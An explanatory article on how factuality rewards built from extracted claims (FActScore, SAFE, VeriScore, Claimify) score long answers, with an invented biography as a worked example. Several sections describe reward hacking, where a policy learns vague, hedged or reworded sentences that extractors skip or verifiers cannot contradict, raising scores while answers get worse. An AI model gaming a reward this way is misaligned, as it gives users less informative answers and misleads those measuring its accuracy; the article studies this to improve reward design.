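# How factuality rewards treat claims that cannot be checked, and when this favours vague answers

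## How a reward built from separate claims works

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that often contains false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. One way to reduce them is to train the model further with a reward for accuracy. This is simple for short factual questions, because a program can compare the model's answer with the known one. Long answers are harder to score. A one-page biography may be mostly right but contain two invented dates and a few remarks too vague to be true or false, and nobody has a list of everything a good biography could include.

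The usual solution is to split the answer into separate claims and score each one. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) did this for biographies written by three commercial systems. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so marking whole sentences right or wrong lost too much detail. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims.

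FActScore was a measuring tool. Later teams used scores of this type for training, at first by ranking stored answers and training the model to prefer the better ones. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) scored new answers during training, which required a much faster checker. The paper adapted the checker from *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), cutting the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

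### From an answer to a number

Here is a short biography of the kind a model might write when asked about the life of Edda Varnholt. Both people in it are invented.

> Edda Varnholt was a scientist. She was born on 3 May 1931. She shared a laboratory with Mina Roskell until she moved to Toronto. She won several awards. Her work changed how many people think.

The model being trained is called the *policy*, because reinforcement learning treats it as something that chooses what to write. It picks each word partly at random, so it can write several different answers to one prompt. Chen and colleagues sampled four answers to each prompt.

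A second program, the *extractor*, turns each answer into a list of separate claims. It is normally a language model too. From the Varnholt biography it might return four:

- Edda Varnholt was a scientist.
- Edda Varnholt was born on 3 May 1931.
- Edda Varnholt shared a laboratory with Mina Roskell.
- Edda Varnholt won several awards.

The extractor has replaced the answer's "she" with the name because each claim has to make sense on its own. This step can introduce errors that are easy to miss. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a podcast about electric vehicles on which the host clashed with John Smith over his support for government regulations. If the extractor shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or health care and reject the claim,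 even though the original sentence was true. Claims also have no natural size. A sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York splits into one claim per state, but an extractor could also extract "California exists". Extractors also follow rules about what to leave out (VeriScore's skips advice, fiction and opinion), which is why the sentence about changing how people think is missing from the list.

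The next step is to search for evidence on each claim. VeriScore submits the claim to Google Search as the query and keeps the title, snippet and link of up to ten results. Some set-ups search a fixed set of documents instead. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the version of VeriScore used as a reward split documents into short chunks and kept the four best matches for each claim.

The *verifier*, usually another language model, then compares the claim with the evidence and labels it *supported* if the evidence backs it, *contradicted* if the evidence conflicts with it, or *unresolved* if the evidence does not settle it. Under VeriScore's definitions, a claim is supported only if the evidence backs every part of it, and contradicted if the evidence conflicts with any part. A claim that gives a founder, a year and a place is therefore contradicted even if only the year is wrong.

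All these labels depend on the evidence used. Min and colleagues define a claim as supported if a chosen source backs it, leaving aside whether it is true. The choice of source has a large effect. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. The share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points for the models that wrote long answers.

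The last step is to calculate *factual precision*, the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims counted. If the verifier supports three of the four Varnholt claims and rejects the birth date, the precision is 75%. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula. Every claim has equal weight, so "was a scientist" adds as much as a correct date of birth would. Min and colleagues list this among their assumptions. They also leave out answers in which the model declines to respond, and they warn that a model can score higher by writing fewer facts. Because precision does not measure how much an answer contains, some evaluations also report a second number. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, for instance, gives both the share of incorrect claims and the number of correct claims per response.

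For training, Chen and colleagues divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, which avoids a division by zero when the extractor returns nothing. The Varnholt biography then gets 3/5, or 0.6. Amatya and colleagues point out that adding one also gives a higher score to an answer with more claims at the same precision. An answer with one claim gets 1/2 if that claim is supported, while an answer with nine claims gets 9/10 if all of them are. Chen and colleagues also tried adding terms for detail and for relevance.

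### From the number to different answers

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, a reward function gives each one a number, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Chen and colleagues used in a modified form. GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the mean reward of its group (the standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation). A positive advantage means that the answer scored above the group mean, and a negative one means that it scored below (*OR Else*, 2026).

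Suppose the policy writes four answers about Varnholt. The first is the biography above, which scores 0.6. The second has four claims, all supported, and scores 4/5, or 0.8. The third has three claims, two of them supported, and scores 0.5. The fourth has one claim, which is supported, and also scores 0.5. The mean is 0.6, so the advantages are 0, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine how probable each next word is. This makes the wording of the 0.8 answer a little more probable and that of the two 0.5 answers a little less. The biography with the rejected date has an advantage of 0, so its wording is not pushed in either direction.

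The effect of an answer on training depends entirely on how its score compares with those of the other answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, makes this point about GRPO in general. If all four answers contain the same vague sentence, it creates no difference in score, so training does little to make it more or less common. Because one set of parameters produces the answers to every prompt, writing habits learned on some prompts spread to others. A policy that scores better without exact dates on a few thousand training prompts will probably give fewer of them elsewhere. This requires no planning by the policy and no knowledge of the scoring rule.

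Such a habit is called *reward hacking* when it raises the score and makes the answers worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates hacking that exploits a verifier's mistakes from hacking that happens even when the verifier is strong, because the reward leaves out something that matters. Vagueness can be the second kind, since a verifier is correct to label "born in the 1930s" as supported when the person was born on 3 May 1931.

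### Statements that the evidence does not settle

Song and colleagues had three annotators compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and left 135 unsettled. The claims came from an extractor designed to skip opinions and similar statements, so the share of unsettled statements in ordinary model prose is presumably higher.

Some claims are *uncheckable*, meaning that no evidence could settle them. These include opinions and assertions with no definite content. Metropolitansky and Larson advise that a claim should be specific enough for a fact-checker to know what evidence to look for. On this ground, their system rejected a sentence about archaeological discoveries that have "changed or challenged our understanding of human history". The last sentence of the Varnholt biography is uncheckable for the same reason, since it is unclear which people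 it refers to and what they thought before.

An *ambiguous* statement has more than one plausible reading, and the context does not settle which is meant. Metropolitansky and Larson distinguish unclear reference, where a word such as "they" could point to several things, from unclear grammar, as in "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", where each company may have done one or both. They treat an ambiguity as resolved if a group of readers would probably agree on the reading. In the biography, "she" in "until she moved to Toronto" could be Varnholt or Roskell. Either reading is easy to check, but if the extractor picks the wrong woman, the verifier may contradict a sentence that is true on the intended reading.

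For some definite claims, the search finds *no evidence*. The fact may be undocumented, the search may have missed the page, or the claim may be false without any source denying it. One of Song and colleagues' examples is the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned the two things together. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of real-world claims for testing fact-checking systems, notes that many fact-checking organisations rate a claim as refuted when they only lack support for it. Its annotators had instructions to label such claims "not enough evidence".

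Finally, the sources may conflict. *CoVer* (2026) defines this as retrieved documents both supporting and refuting the same single fact, and distinguishes it from a complex claim that is half true and half false. If one obituary gives Varnholt's birthday as 3 May and another as 5 March, extracting the claim more carefully doesn't help. Such conflict seems to be uncommon, at least in search snippets, since it accounts for only 7 of the 135 unsettled claims in Song and colleagues' sample.

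In practice, labelling schemes separate these cases less sharply than the definitions do. The instructions in *VeriTrail* (2025) let annotators also use the "conflicting evidence" label for a claim with two readings if the evidence supports only one of them. More often the differences disappear altogether. Song and colleagues merged contradicted and unresolved claims into a single "unsupported" label because contradictions were rare. The verifier in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes unverifiable claims from false ones, but only the supported label counts as support.

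As Amatya and colleagues observe, a true claim without retrieved support therefore gets the same label as a false one. To measure how often this kind of checking goes wrong, two of them labelled 300 claims by hand. On the claims where the two labellers agreed, VeriScore was right in 97% of its acceptances and 65% of its rejections. So a rejection is much weaker evidence that a claim is wrong than an acceptance is that it is right. A policy that states true but poorly documented details will lose reward for some of them.

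Unlike all of these, a *generic claim* can be checked at once against the evidence. "Edda Varnholt was a scientist" is true, and almost any page about her would support it. But generic claims have low *specificity*, meaning they rule out little. "Born in 1931" is more specific than "born in the 1930s", and "was a scientist" rules out very little about anybody with a biography. Extractors can produce even emptier claims. Song and colleagues' annotators complained that an earlier system, SAFE, returned "3.2 is a number" and "Longwood House is a place". *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites earlier work showing that trivially true claims inflate factuality scores, and uses a separate test to remove such claims.

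"She won several awards" is somewhere between a generic claim and an uncheckable one. A page that lists any four prizes supports it. But a vague claim can still be judged unsupported. One system that Min and colleagues tested wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan "has donated money to various charities and organizations over the years". His Wikipedia page doesn't mention this, and the annotators marked the claim as not supported.

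For the Varnholt biography the possibilities look like this:

| Sentence | What it is | What could happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| Edda Varnholt was a scientist. | Generic claim | Supported by nearly any page about her. |
| She was born on 3 May 1931. | Precise claim | Supported if the sources give this date, contradicted if they give another. Unresolved if they give none or conflict. |
| She shared a laboratory with Mina Roskell until she moved to Toronto. | Ambiguous reference | The extractor may choose one woman, rightly or wrongly, or leave out the move or the whole sentence. |
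| She won several awards. | Vague claim | Supported if a page lists a few prizes, unresolved if none does. A contradiction would need a source on which she won one or none. |
| Her work changed how many people think. | Uncheckable statement | The extractor may drop it. If it gets through, the proper label is unresolved, though a verifier may accept it on the strength of a flattering obituary. |

### What will training produce?

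The sentence with the birth date is the most useful of the five to a reader and the easiest to get wrong. The central question about these rewards is what training will produce if precise claims risk a penalty that vague ones avoid.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a reward of exactly this form. It gives each sentence of a model's reasoning 1 if the evidence entails it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. (A separate reward covers the final answer.) Under the same rule, a wrong birthday in the biography loses a point, while the sentence about changing how people think scores 0. The vague sentence avoids the penalty, but a policy that usually gets birthdays right would score higher by stating them. The rule gives more reason to replace the date with "born in the 1930s", which earns the full point whenever the exact date would and can still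 earn it when the date is a few years off. These incentives change if the reward leaves neutral sentences out of the count or penalises them.

Min and colleagues assumed that whether a source supports a claim is beyond debate. They chose biographies partly because they "contain specific (not vague) information", which made the assumption reasonable for models not trained on the score. Once the score becomes the reward, the policy can drift towards text for which the assumption fails. It may write "the 1930s" instead of "3 May 1931", even for people whose date of birth it would have got right.

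## Which sentences the extractor turns into claims

If the extractor skips a sentence, that sentence is never checked and doesn't affect the score, however wrong or empty it is. The extraction rules therefore determine which kinds of writing are risky for the policy and which are safe. Researchers wrote most of these rules for evaluation, where they mainly wanted to be fair to the model under test. FActScore splits everything in an answer into claims. SAFE does the same, then repairs and filters the claims. VeriScore extracts only checkable events and states, and Claimify also requires the sentence to have a clear interpretation.

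### Four procedures

FActScore (2023) has the simplest procedure. Min and colleagues split each answer into sentences and sent each sentence on its own to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The prompt contained eight worked examples of sentences broken into "independent facts". One is about the astronaut Michael Collins, who joined NASA's third group of astronauts in 1963 and was later a back-up pilot for Gemini 7. It is broken into eight claims, five of which give the same fact in increasing detail, from Collins becoming an astronaut to Collins becoming one of the third group selected by NASA in 1963. Human experts who corrected InstructGPT's lists merged claims in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%, so InstructGPT split sentences too finely more often than too coarsely.

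Because the model receives one sentence at a time, it can't determine who "he" refers to. This did little harm for biographies, since the verifier checked every claim against the Wikipedia article about one known person.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, had to deal with the problem. As *HalluLens* (2025) describes it, SAFE kept the splitting into facts but replaced the fixed source with a search engine, and a claim about an unnamed "he" makes a useless search query. SAFE therefore works in three steps:

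1. It splits each sentence with FActScore's prompt, adding only a short description of the task.
2. It sends each claim back to a language model, together with the whole answer, to replace vague references with names.
3. It asks a model whether each claim is relevant enough to check.

Song and colleagues tested the relevance step on five texts. It removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One relevant claim it removed gave the building dates of a Sicilian castle, in an answer to a question about beautiful castles. The other removals were tautologies or weren't claims.

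Song and colleagues' VeriScore does not assume that every sentence contains a claim. It defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. The extractor processes the answer one sentence at a time. It also sees up to three sentences before the current one, up to one after it, and the user's question if there was one. It extracts claims only from the current sentence and uses the rest to replace pronouns with names. The prompt excludes stories, personal experience, hypotheticals, opinions, advice and instructions. If nothing is left, the output is "No verifiable claim". One of the worked examples is a sentence that quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett and then speculates that NBA history might have gone differently if he had changed teams. The extractor should return only the claim that Garnett said the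 quoted words.

To compare VeriScore's extractor with SAFE's, Song and colleagues took 15 texts from each of eight sources, including biographies, history answers, short stories and raw web pages. Three annotators compared the two lists of claims for every text. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of the 360 judgements, and 19 of those preferences were marginal. All three agreed on 99 of the 120 texts. However, the design helped VeriScore. The annotators had to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore's prompt aims for. To save time, the researchers also left out SAFE's relevance step, the only step that could have removed unwanted claims from SAFE's lists.

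They also counted how many claims VeriScore extracted per sentence when GPT-4 answered 200 prompts of each type. Short stories gave 0.03 claims per sentence, or about one claim per story, since a story had 34 sentences on average. Answers to prompts that people had shared from their ChatGPT conversations gave 0.92, lay explanations 1.71, biographies 2.08 and continuations of recent non-fiction books 2.31. This is the order one would hope for, but the ratio doesn't measure how much checkable content the extractor missed.

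Claimify (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) divides the work into more stages. In the selection stage, a model decides whether a sentence contains anything specific and verifiable and, if so, rewrites it to keep only that part. For example, it removes "mind blowing" but keeps the number in a sentence about an explosion that spins a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. The disambiguation stage then looks for unclear references and grammar. If the question and the preceding sentences resolve the ambiguity, the model rewrites the sentence to make it clear. Otherwise, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Both stages run three times per sentence, and at least two runs of each must succeed for the sentence to go on. A model then splits the sentence into claims and puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity]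 has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Claimify's prompt does not count vagueness or generality as ambiguity, so a vague sentence can still pass. In one of its examples, a sentence saying that executives "were involved in the early days" of a company is labelled vague but still passes.

FActScore and SAFE now serve mostly as points of comparison. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore, and *ElementCheck* (2026) includes SAFE among its baselines, alongside VeriScore. VeriScore has stayed in use longer because Chen and colleagues and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* both took their training reward from it. Claimify's practice of extracting no claims from some sentences has also spread. The extraction prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) allows the output "No verifiable claim" or "Cannot be decontextualized" instead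 of a list of claims.

### The Varnholt biography under two of them

Applying the FActScore and Claimify rules by hand to the invented biography gives roughly this:

| Sentence | FActScore's claims | Claimify's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Edda Varnholt was a scientist. | Edda Varnholt was a scientist. | Edda Varnholt was a scientist. |
| She was born on 3 May 1931. | She was born on 3 May 1931. | Edda Varnholt was born on 3 May 1931. |
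| She shared a laboratory with Mina Roskell until she moved to Toronto. | She shared a laboratory with Mina Roskell. She moved to Toronto. She shared a laboratory with Mina Roskell until she moved to Toronto. | None, if readers would disagree about who moved. |
| She won several awards. | She won several awards. | Edda Varnholt won several awards. |
| Her work changed how many people think. | Her work changed how many people think. | None. |

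A real model might split the sentences slightly differently, and Claimify's selection stage could conceivably reject the awards as too general. But suppose the lists are as shown, the birth date is wrong, the verifier finds no support for the last sentence, and every other claim is supported. FActScore's list then has five supported claims out of seven, a precision of 71%, and Claimify's has two out of three, or 67%.

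Suppose the policy replaces the wrong date with "She grew up in a time of great change." FActScore turns this into a claim, and unless a lenient verifier accepts it, the precision stays at 71%. Deleting the date would have given five out of six, or 83%. Claimify skips the new sentence because it contains nothing specific, so the precision rises to 100%. Deleting the date would also have given 100%, but the vague sentence keeps the biography's length. A second reward for fuller answers would therefore favour the vague sentence over deletion.

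The sentence about the laboratory has a similar effect. If Claimify discards it, the policy gets no reward for a true statement about Roskell and would get no penalty for an invented one.

### How much checkable content gets through

Metropolitansky and Larson tested how well extractors identify sentences that contain factual claims. They used 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that writes from web search results. At least two of three annotators checked each of the 6,490 sentences for a factual claim, and the annotators labelled 63% as containing one. Claimify's decision on whether to extract a claim matched the annotators' label for 92% of sentences, compared with 79% for VeriScore and 65% for SAFE. SAFE scored low because it extracted claims from nearly every sentence.

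A sentence can yield a claim and still lose its content. From the statement that the iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes, a poor extractor might take only that the flag is iconic and has numerous stars and stripes. So the researchers also had a model break each sentence into its pieces of information, mark each piece as checkable or not, and decide whether the extracted claims contained it. These are the results with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, doing the extraction:

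| Extractor | Checkable pieces captured | Uncheckable pieces kept out | Sentences yielding a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 87% | 26% | 99% |
| VeriScore | 56% | 97% | 40% |
| Claimify | 88% | 89% | 58% |

VeriScore extracted almost no opinions as claims, but it missed nearly half of the checkable content. A fact-checker could have looked up 63% of the pieces it left out.

The test comes from Claimify's designers, one of whom was among the three annotators, and it uses a single set of answers. When the researchers checked 80 sentences by hand, they agreed with 97% of the model's decisions about whether a piece had got through. More seriously, VeriScore's deficit depends on which model runs the prompt. On a combined score for keeping checkable pieces in and uncheckable pieces out, Claimify beat VeriScore by 84 to 63 with GPT-4o, but the two were level at about 75 with Mistral Large and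 about 77 with DeepSeek-V3. So the 56% applies to VeriScore's prompt as run by one model. A team that swaps the extractor model in its reward can change which sentences count, even with the same prompt.

Claimify's disambiguation stage discarded only 5.4% of sentences with Mistral Large, 3.2% with GPT-4o and 2.4% with DeepSeek-V3. Nobody checked how often these discards were correct, which the paper lists as future work. Without the disambiguation stage, Claimify's combined score fell from 84 to 76. Without the selection stage, it fell to 54, so most of the gain comes from deciding what is checkable before splitting sentences into claims.

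Speed affects coverage too, because a reward has to score thousands of answers. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to score a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, using 14 extractor calls, 23 searches and 23 verifier calls. The paper's replacement, VeriFastScore, uses each sentence unchanged as a search query and pools the results, around 186 snippets. A small model with 8 billion parameters, trained on VeriScore's output, then takes the answer and the snippets and lists and labels the claims in a single pass.

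VeriFastScore's whole process ran 6.6 times faster than VeriScore's, and the two systems' scores correlated at 0.80, compared with 0.33 for GPT-4o prompted with examples. They agreed less on individual claims. VeriFastScore gave 66% of VeriScore's claims the same label and 18% a different one, and it missed 15%. Rajendhran and colleagues propose using the system for training as well as evaluation. As a reward, it would miss some claims that VeriScore extracts, in addition to those VeriScore already misses. Because it searches before extracting claims, the evidence it finds also depends on how the answer is worded. "She moved there in 1962" makes a much worse query than a sentence that names the person and the city.

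### Fairer evaluation, cheaper sentences

There is a strong case for leaving out sentences that cannot be checked when the aim is to compare models. Annotators found that SAFE had extracted "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV" as facts to look up. No search could support the second, and a model that writes a pleasant anecdote on request shouldn't lose points for it. A more troubling example comes from Min and colleagues' data, where one system wrote that the life of Zamfir Arbore, a little-known Romanian figure, was not well documented. The annotators marked this as not supported, so the admission counted against the system exactly as an invented fact would have. Claimify's rules exclude statements about missing information, so under them the same sentence would not lower the score.

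A model trained on a factuality score adapts to which sentences the extractor exempts, unlike one that is only being evaluated. If a false date lowers the score and a remark about changing times doesn't, training favours the remark whenever the two appear in competing answers to the same prompt. With GPT-4o as the extractor, VeriScore exempted about 60% of the sentences in the Copilot answers by returning no claims for them.

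A policy can also use these exclusions to rephrase a risky statement so that the extractor skips it. Claimify gives "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as an example of a sentence without a verifiable claim, and it also rejects a sentence about something that "could revolutionize" transplantation. A policy can therefore write that a treatment might affect survival rates instead of stating what effect it had, or turn the statement into advice or an opinion. A fair extractor exempts these forms because they are legitimate, and the hedged version is often the accurate one, but the extractor cannot tell whether a hedge reflects real doubt.

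Claimify can also leave checkable claims unchecked because it discards sentences whose ambiguity it cannot resolve. It discarded one, attributed to CNN, saying that solar power emits no greenhouse gas and could dominate the US electricity grid within 10 years. The phrase "10 years from now" had no fixed starting point, and it was unclear whether the prediction was CNN's or the writer's, so the checkable statement about emissions was discarded too. This affects at most one sentence in twenty in ordinary text, but the rate could rise under training, since one ambiguous "they" or "recently" can keep everything else in its sentence from being checked.

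Splitting every sentence into claims avoids this problem but brings back the unfairness. FActScore and SAFE penalise empty remarks, but also jokes, anecdotes and honest admissions. None of the four papers trained a model against its own extractor, so this argument covers what the rules reward and doesn't establish what a policy will learn.

### When the wording changes the count

The same information can produce different numbers of claims depending on how the policy phrases it. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence calling Longwood House, Napoleon's last home, one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. SAFE split it into four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the sentence is true and the rest of the answer is one false claim, precision is 50% when the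 extractor counts the sentence as one claim and 80% when it counts it as four. Overlap can also multiply errors. If the house were not a museum, three of the four claims would be false. A similar dependence between claims appears in FActScore, where annotators marked the claim that a programme is a TV show "irrelevant" because the performer had not appeared in it. The published percentages add up only if irrelevant claims stay in the denominator.

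VeriScore mostly avoids such overlaps because it keeps an event together with its time and place. This can favour vague answers. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" and "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA" each count as one claim, so the longer version earns no more credit and can also fail on the year or the place. Under FActScore's overlapping split, a wrong year would make only one of several claims false. The extractor's definition of a single claim therefore determines whether a precise detail brings a chance of extra credit or only extra risk.

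*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) takes an approach between those of VeriScore and RefChecker. The paper's example is a sentence giving France's population as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore extracts one claim from it. RefChecker, which extracts short triples of subject, relation and object, separates the population figure from its year and its exclusion, so the verifier checks the figure without the conditions that make it true. TriQua keeps these qualifiers attached to the core statement. The verifier sees everything together and marks the part that is wrong, and each part counts separately in the score. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores were modestly closer to human scores than VeriScore's, with an average error 4 to 10% smaller. For a training reward, it is more interesting that a correct year earns separate credit.

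Splitting a sentence into claims can also change its meaning. In FActScore's example about Collins, one claim extracted from "back-up Command Module Pilot" is that he served as the Command Module Pilot. Collins did hold that post later, on Apollo 11, but that isn't in the sentence. SAFE reuses FActScore's prompt, including this example. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, the source text implied 99% of the claims from VeriScore and Claimify and 97% of those from SAFE, so outright distortion is fairly rare.

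Lost context is more common. The same researchers measured it by writing a version of each claim with all the available context restored, searching for evidence on both versions and comparing the verdicts. For each of SAFE, VeriScore and Claimify, the verdict changed between supported and unsupported for about one claim in eight. Slightly more than half of these changes favoured the policy, with the bare claim supported and the full one unsupported.

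Pronouns are the familiar source of such errors. FActScore's extractor took the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, but the claim alone could be about many people. An extractor can also resolve a reference wrongly. One answer in the Copilot set listed eight medical advances and said "these technologies" could make care more affordable, referring only to the seventh, digital health. The extractor applied this to all eight. The answer might be right and the claim wrong, and the policy would be penalised for the extractor's mistake.

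A missing date is harder to catch than an unclear pronoun. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no phrase with two readings, so Claimify may extract it as a claim even though it doesn't say when. Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge this gap and explain that rejecting every undated sentence would leave too little to check. But a policy benefits from omitting the date, because the search then only has to find one period in which unemployment fell, whereas a dated claim has to be right about its date.

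Some content reaches the reader without being stated as a claim. VeriScore skips the comparison of betacyanin, a red plant pigment, to a superhero cape, though readers presumably infer that the pigment protects the plant, which could be checked. From a sentence saying that survival rates tripled after a drug's approval, "highlighting the power of modern medicine", a good extractor takes only the claim about survival rates. That claim can pass verification if the order of events is right, but many readers will conclude that the drug caused the improvement.

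When a sentence states a cause outright, splitting it into claims can lose the causal link. One of Song and colleagues' examples says that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Splitting it gives one claim about the victory and another about the reputation. A search can check both, but neither contains "solidified", so the policy gets credit for the parts and the link goes unchecked. The same thing happened with a sentence in the Copilot set saying that music releases brain chemicals such as dopamine. One extractor returned that music releases brain chemicals and that dopamine is a brain chemical. Both could be true even if music released no dopamine.

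VeriScore keeps such sentences whole, which makes its claims longer outside biography. In samples of 200 claims from each, FActScore's claims about people averaged 7 words and VeriScore's claims from lay explanations averaged 12. A long claim preserves the link but is harder to verify. Three annotators who judged the whole claim about Norris against the same search results reached three different conclusions.

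## Claims the verifier can neither support nor contradict

Long claims are harder to settle because, under the definitions of Song and colleagues, every part needs support. A claim counts as unresolved if some part has no evidence either way, or has evidence on both sides. (This overlaps with their definition of a contradicted claim. A claim with one contradicted part and one undocumented part fits both, so its label depends on the verifier.)

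One missing detail is therefore enough to leave a claim unresolved. Suppose the policy writes that Edda Varnholt shared a laboratory with Mina Roskell in Montreal from 1955 to 1962, and the search finds an obituary that confirms everything except the end date, which it doesn't mention. The policy then gets no reward for the parts that the obituary confirms. If each part of a true claim independently had a 90% chance of appearing in the search results, a one-part claim would be supported 90% of the time and a four-part claim 66% of the time. The real drop is probably smaller because the parts aren't independent, since a page that gives the place often gives the year too.

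In practice, a language model applies these definitions by reading the claim and the evidence and outputting a label, or a smaller model outputs a number for how well the evidence supports the claim. The result depends heavily on the choice of model. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search feature, ran two verifiers on the same 2,000 claims. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, found no support for 28.8% of them, and a general language model found none for 11.0%. Only 8.7% failed both checks.

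### How many claims stay unresolved

Human annotators also left 135 of the 320 claims in Song and colleagues' sample unresolved. For 128 of these, some part of the claim had no evidence for or against it, and for the other 7 the sources conflicted.

Three annotators independently labelled 50 of the 320 claims and all agreed on 41, including 15 they labelled unresolved. Some of the 15 were too general to check. One gave the journal and year, 2019, of a systematic review on sex differences in the effects of nicotine but didn't identify the review. For the others, the search results didn't cover some part of the claim, or covered the parts but not the connection between them.

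Song and colleagues' merged "unsupported" label covers 144 claims in this sample, or 45% of the total. The evidence conflicted with only 9 of the 144, and the annotators could not tell whether the rest were true, so the 45% is not an error rate. Song and colleagues also trained their open verifier on 13,403 examples that carry only the two merged labels. A team that builds a reward on this verifier can't separate false claims from undocumented ones without retraining it.

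Contradictions can be more common than this. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,913 claims from the answers of eleven models to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Annotators found that 13.1% of the claims were false and that 29.2% could not be settled. That is about two unresolved claims for every contradicted one, compared with 15 in the 2024 study. The questions probably explain much of the difference, since they concern rumours that official sources have had reason to correct. The labelling rules also favoured definite verdicts, because a claim received a definite label if one annotator found evidence for or against it and the other two found none.

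For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. A language model then checked a random sample against Wikipedia. Where Wikipedia covered the subject, only 1.2% of the claims were contradicted, but 30.5% were neither supported nor contradicted.

| Source of the claims | Supported | Contradicted | Unresolved | Uncheckable |
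|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues: answers to many kinds of prompt, checked against search snippets | 55.0% | 2.8% | 42.2% | Mostly skipped by the extractor |
| Niwa and colleagues: answers about rumours, checked against approved websites | 48.6% | 13.1% | 29.2% | 9.1% |
| Saeed and Razniewski: encyclopedia articles, checked against Wikipedia | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | Mostly skipped by the extractor |

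The share of unresolved claims is large in all three samples, while the share of contradicted claims varies about tenfold. The amount of information lost in the merged label therefore depends on what people ask the model.

### Vague claims and undocumented ones

A claim can stay unresolved because it is vague, or because it is precise and true but recorded only in a university archive or on a page that the search missed. Labelling schemes often give both kinds of claim the same label. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking statements in peer reviews against the paper under review, uses "Not Determined" for claims that are too vague, claims that depend on outside knowledge and claims that the paper does not address.

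Song and colleagues picked 15 unresolved claims at random and investigated by hand why they were unresolved. Two were too vague to check, including one about a group of archaeologists who dug up Roman weapons "on a sweltering summer afternoon". One was true, but the search snippet had left out the line of the web page that confirmed it. For the other 12, further searching found only weak evidence against one claim. The sample is too small for reliable percentages, but it suggests that claims are more often unresolved because evidence is missing than because they are vague, at least after an extractor has removed the emptiest sentences.

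Some claims are hard to place in either group. One of the paper's examples is that Germany is "maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing global landscape". Song and colleagues say this is hard to verify because a checker would have to draw on many documents. But the claim is also vague, because it is unclear what evidence would count against it.

When a search fails to settle a claim, it has usually returned pages, but they don't address the claim. In the Japanese data, only 2 of the 1,913 claims had no candidate page. The annotators saw at most ten pages per claim, all from a list of approved websites and none of them PDFs, so a fact published only in a PDF report would have stayed unresolved.

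A second, narrower search can find evidence that the first one missed. For complex sentences, *ElementCheck* labels each pair of linked entities separately. If some pairs stay unresolved, it writes a new claim about that part of the sentence, searches again and checks the new results. The sentence stays unresolved only if this also fails. Even then, the claim isn't necessarily vague, because it may be a true fact that nobody has put online.

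### Why obscure subjects suffer

In Saeed and Razniewski's articles, unresolved claims became much more common further from the starting subject. The model started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and each later article took its subject from a link in an earlier one. One link away from Bush, Wikipedia supported 94% of the claims and left 4% unresolved, although these figures come from only ten articles. Six links away, it supported 56% and left 43% unresolved. The contradicted share never rose above 2%.

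Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't state more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that the evidence instead doesn't cover what it knows. Their figures don't establish this. Wikipedia can't contradict an invented detail about something it doesn't cover, so some of the unresolved claims may well be false. The figures do show that a score based on supported claims falls steeply as subjects become more obscure, whatever share of the claims is true.

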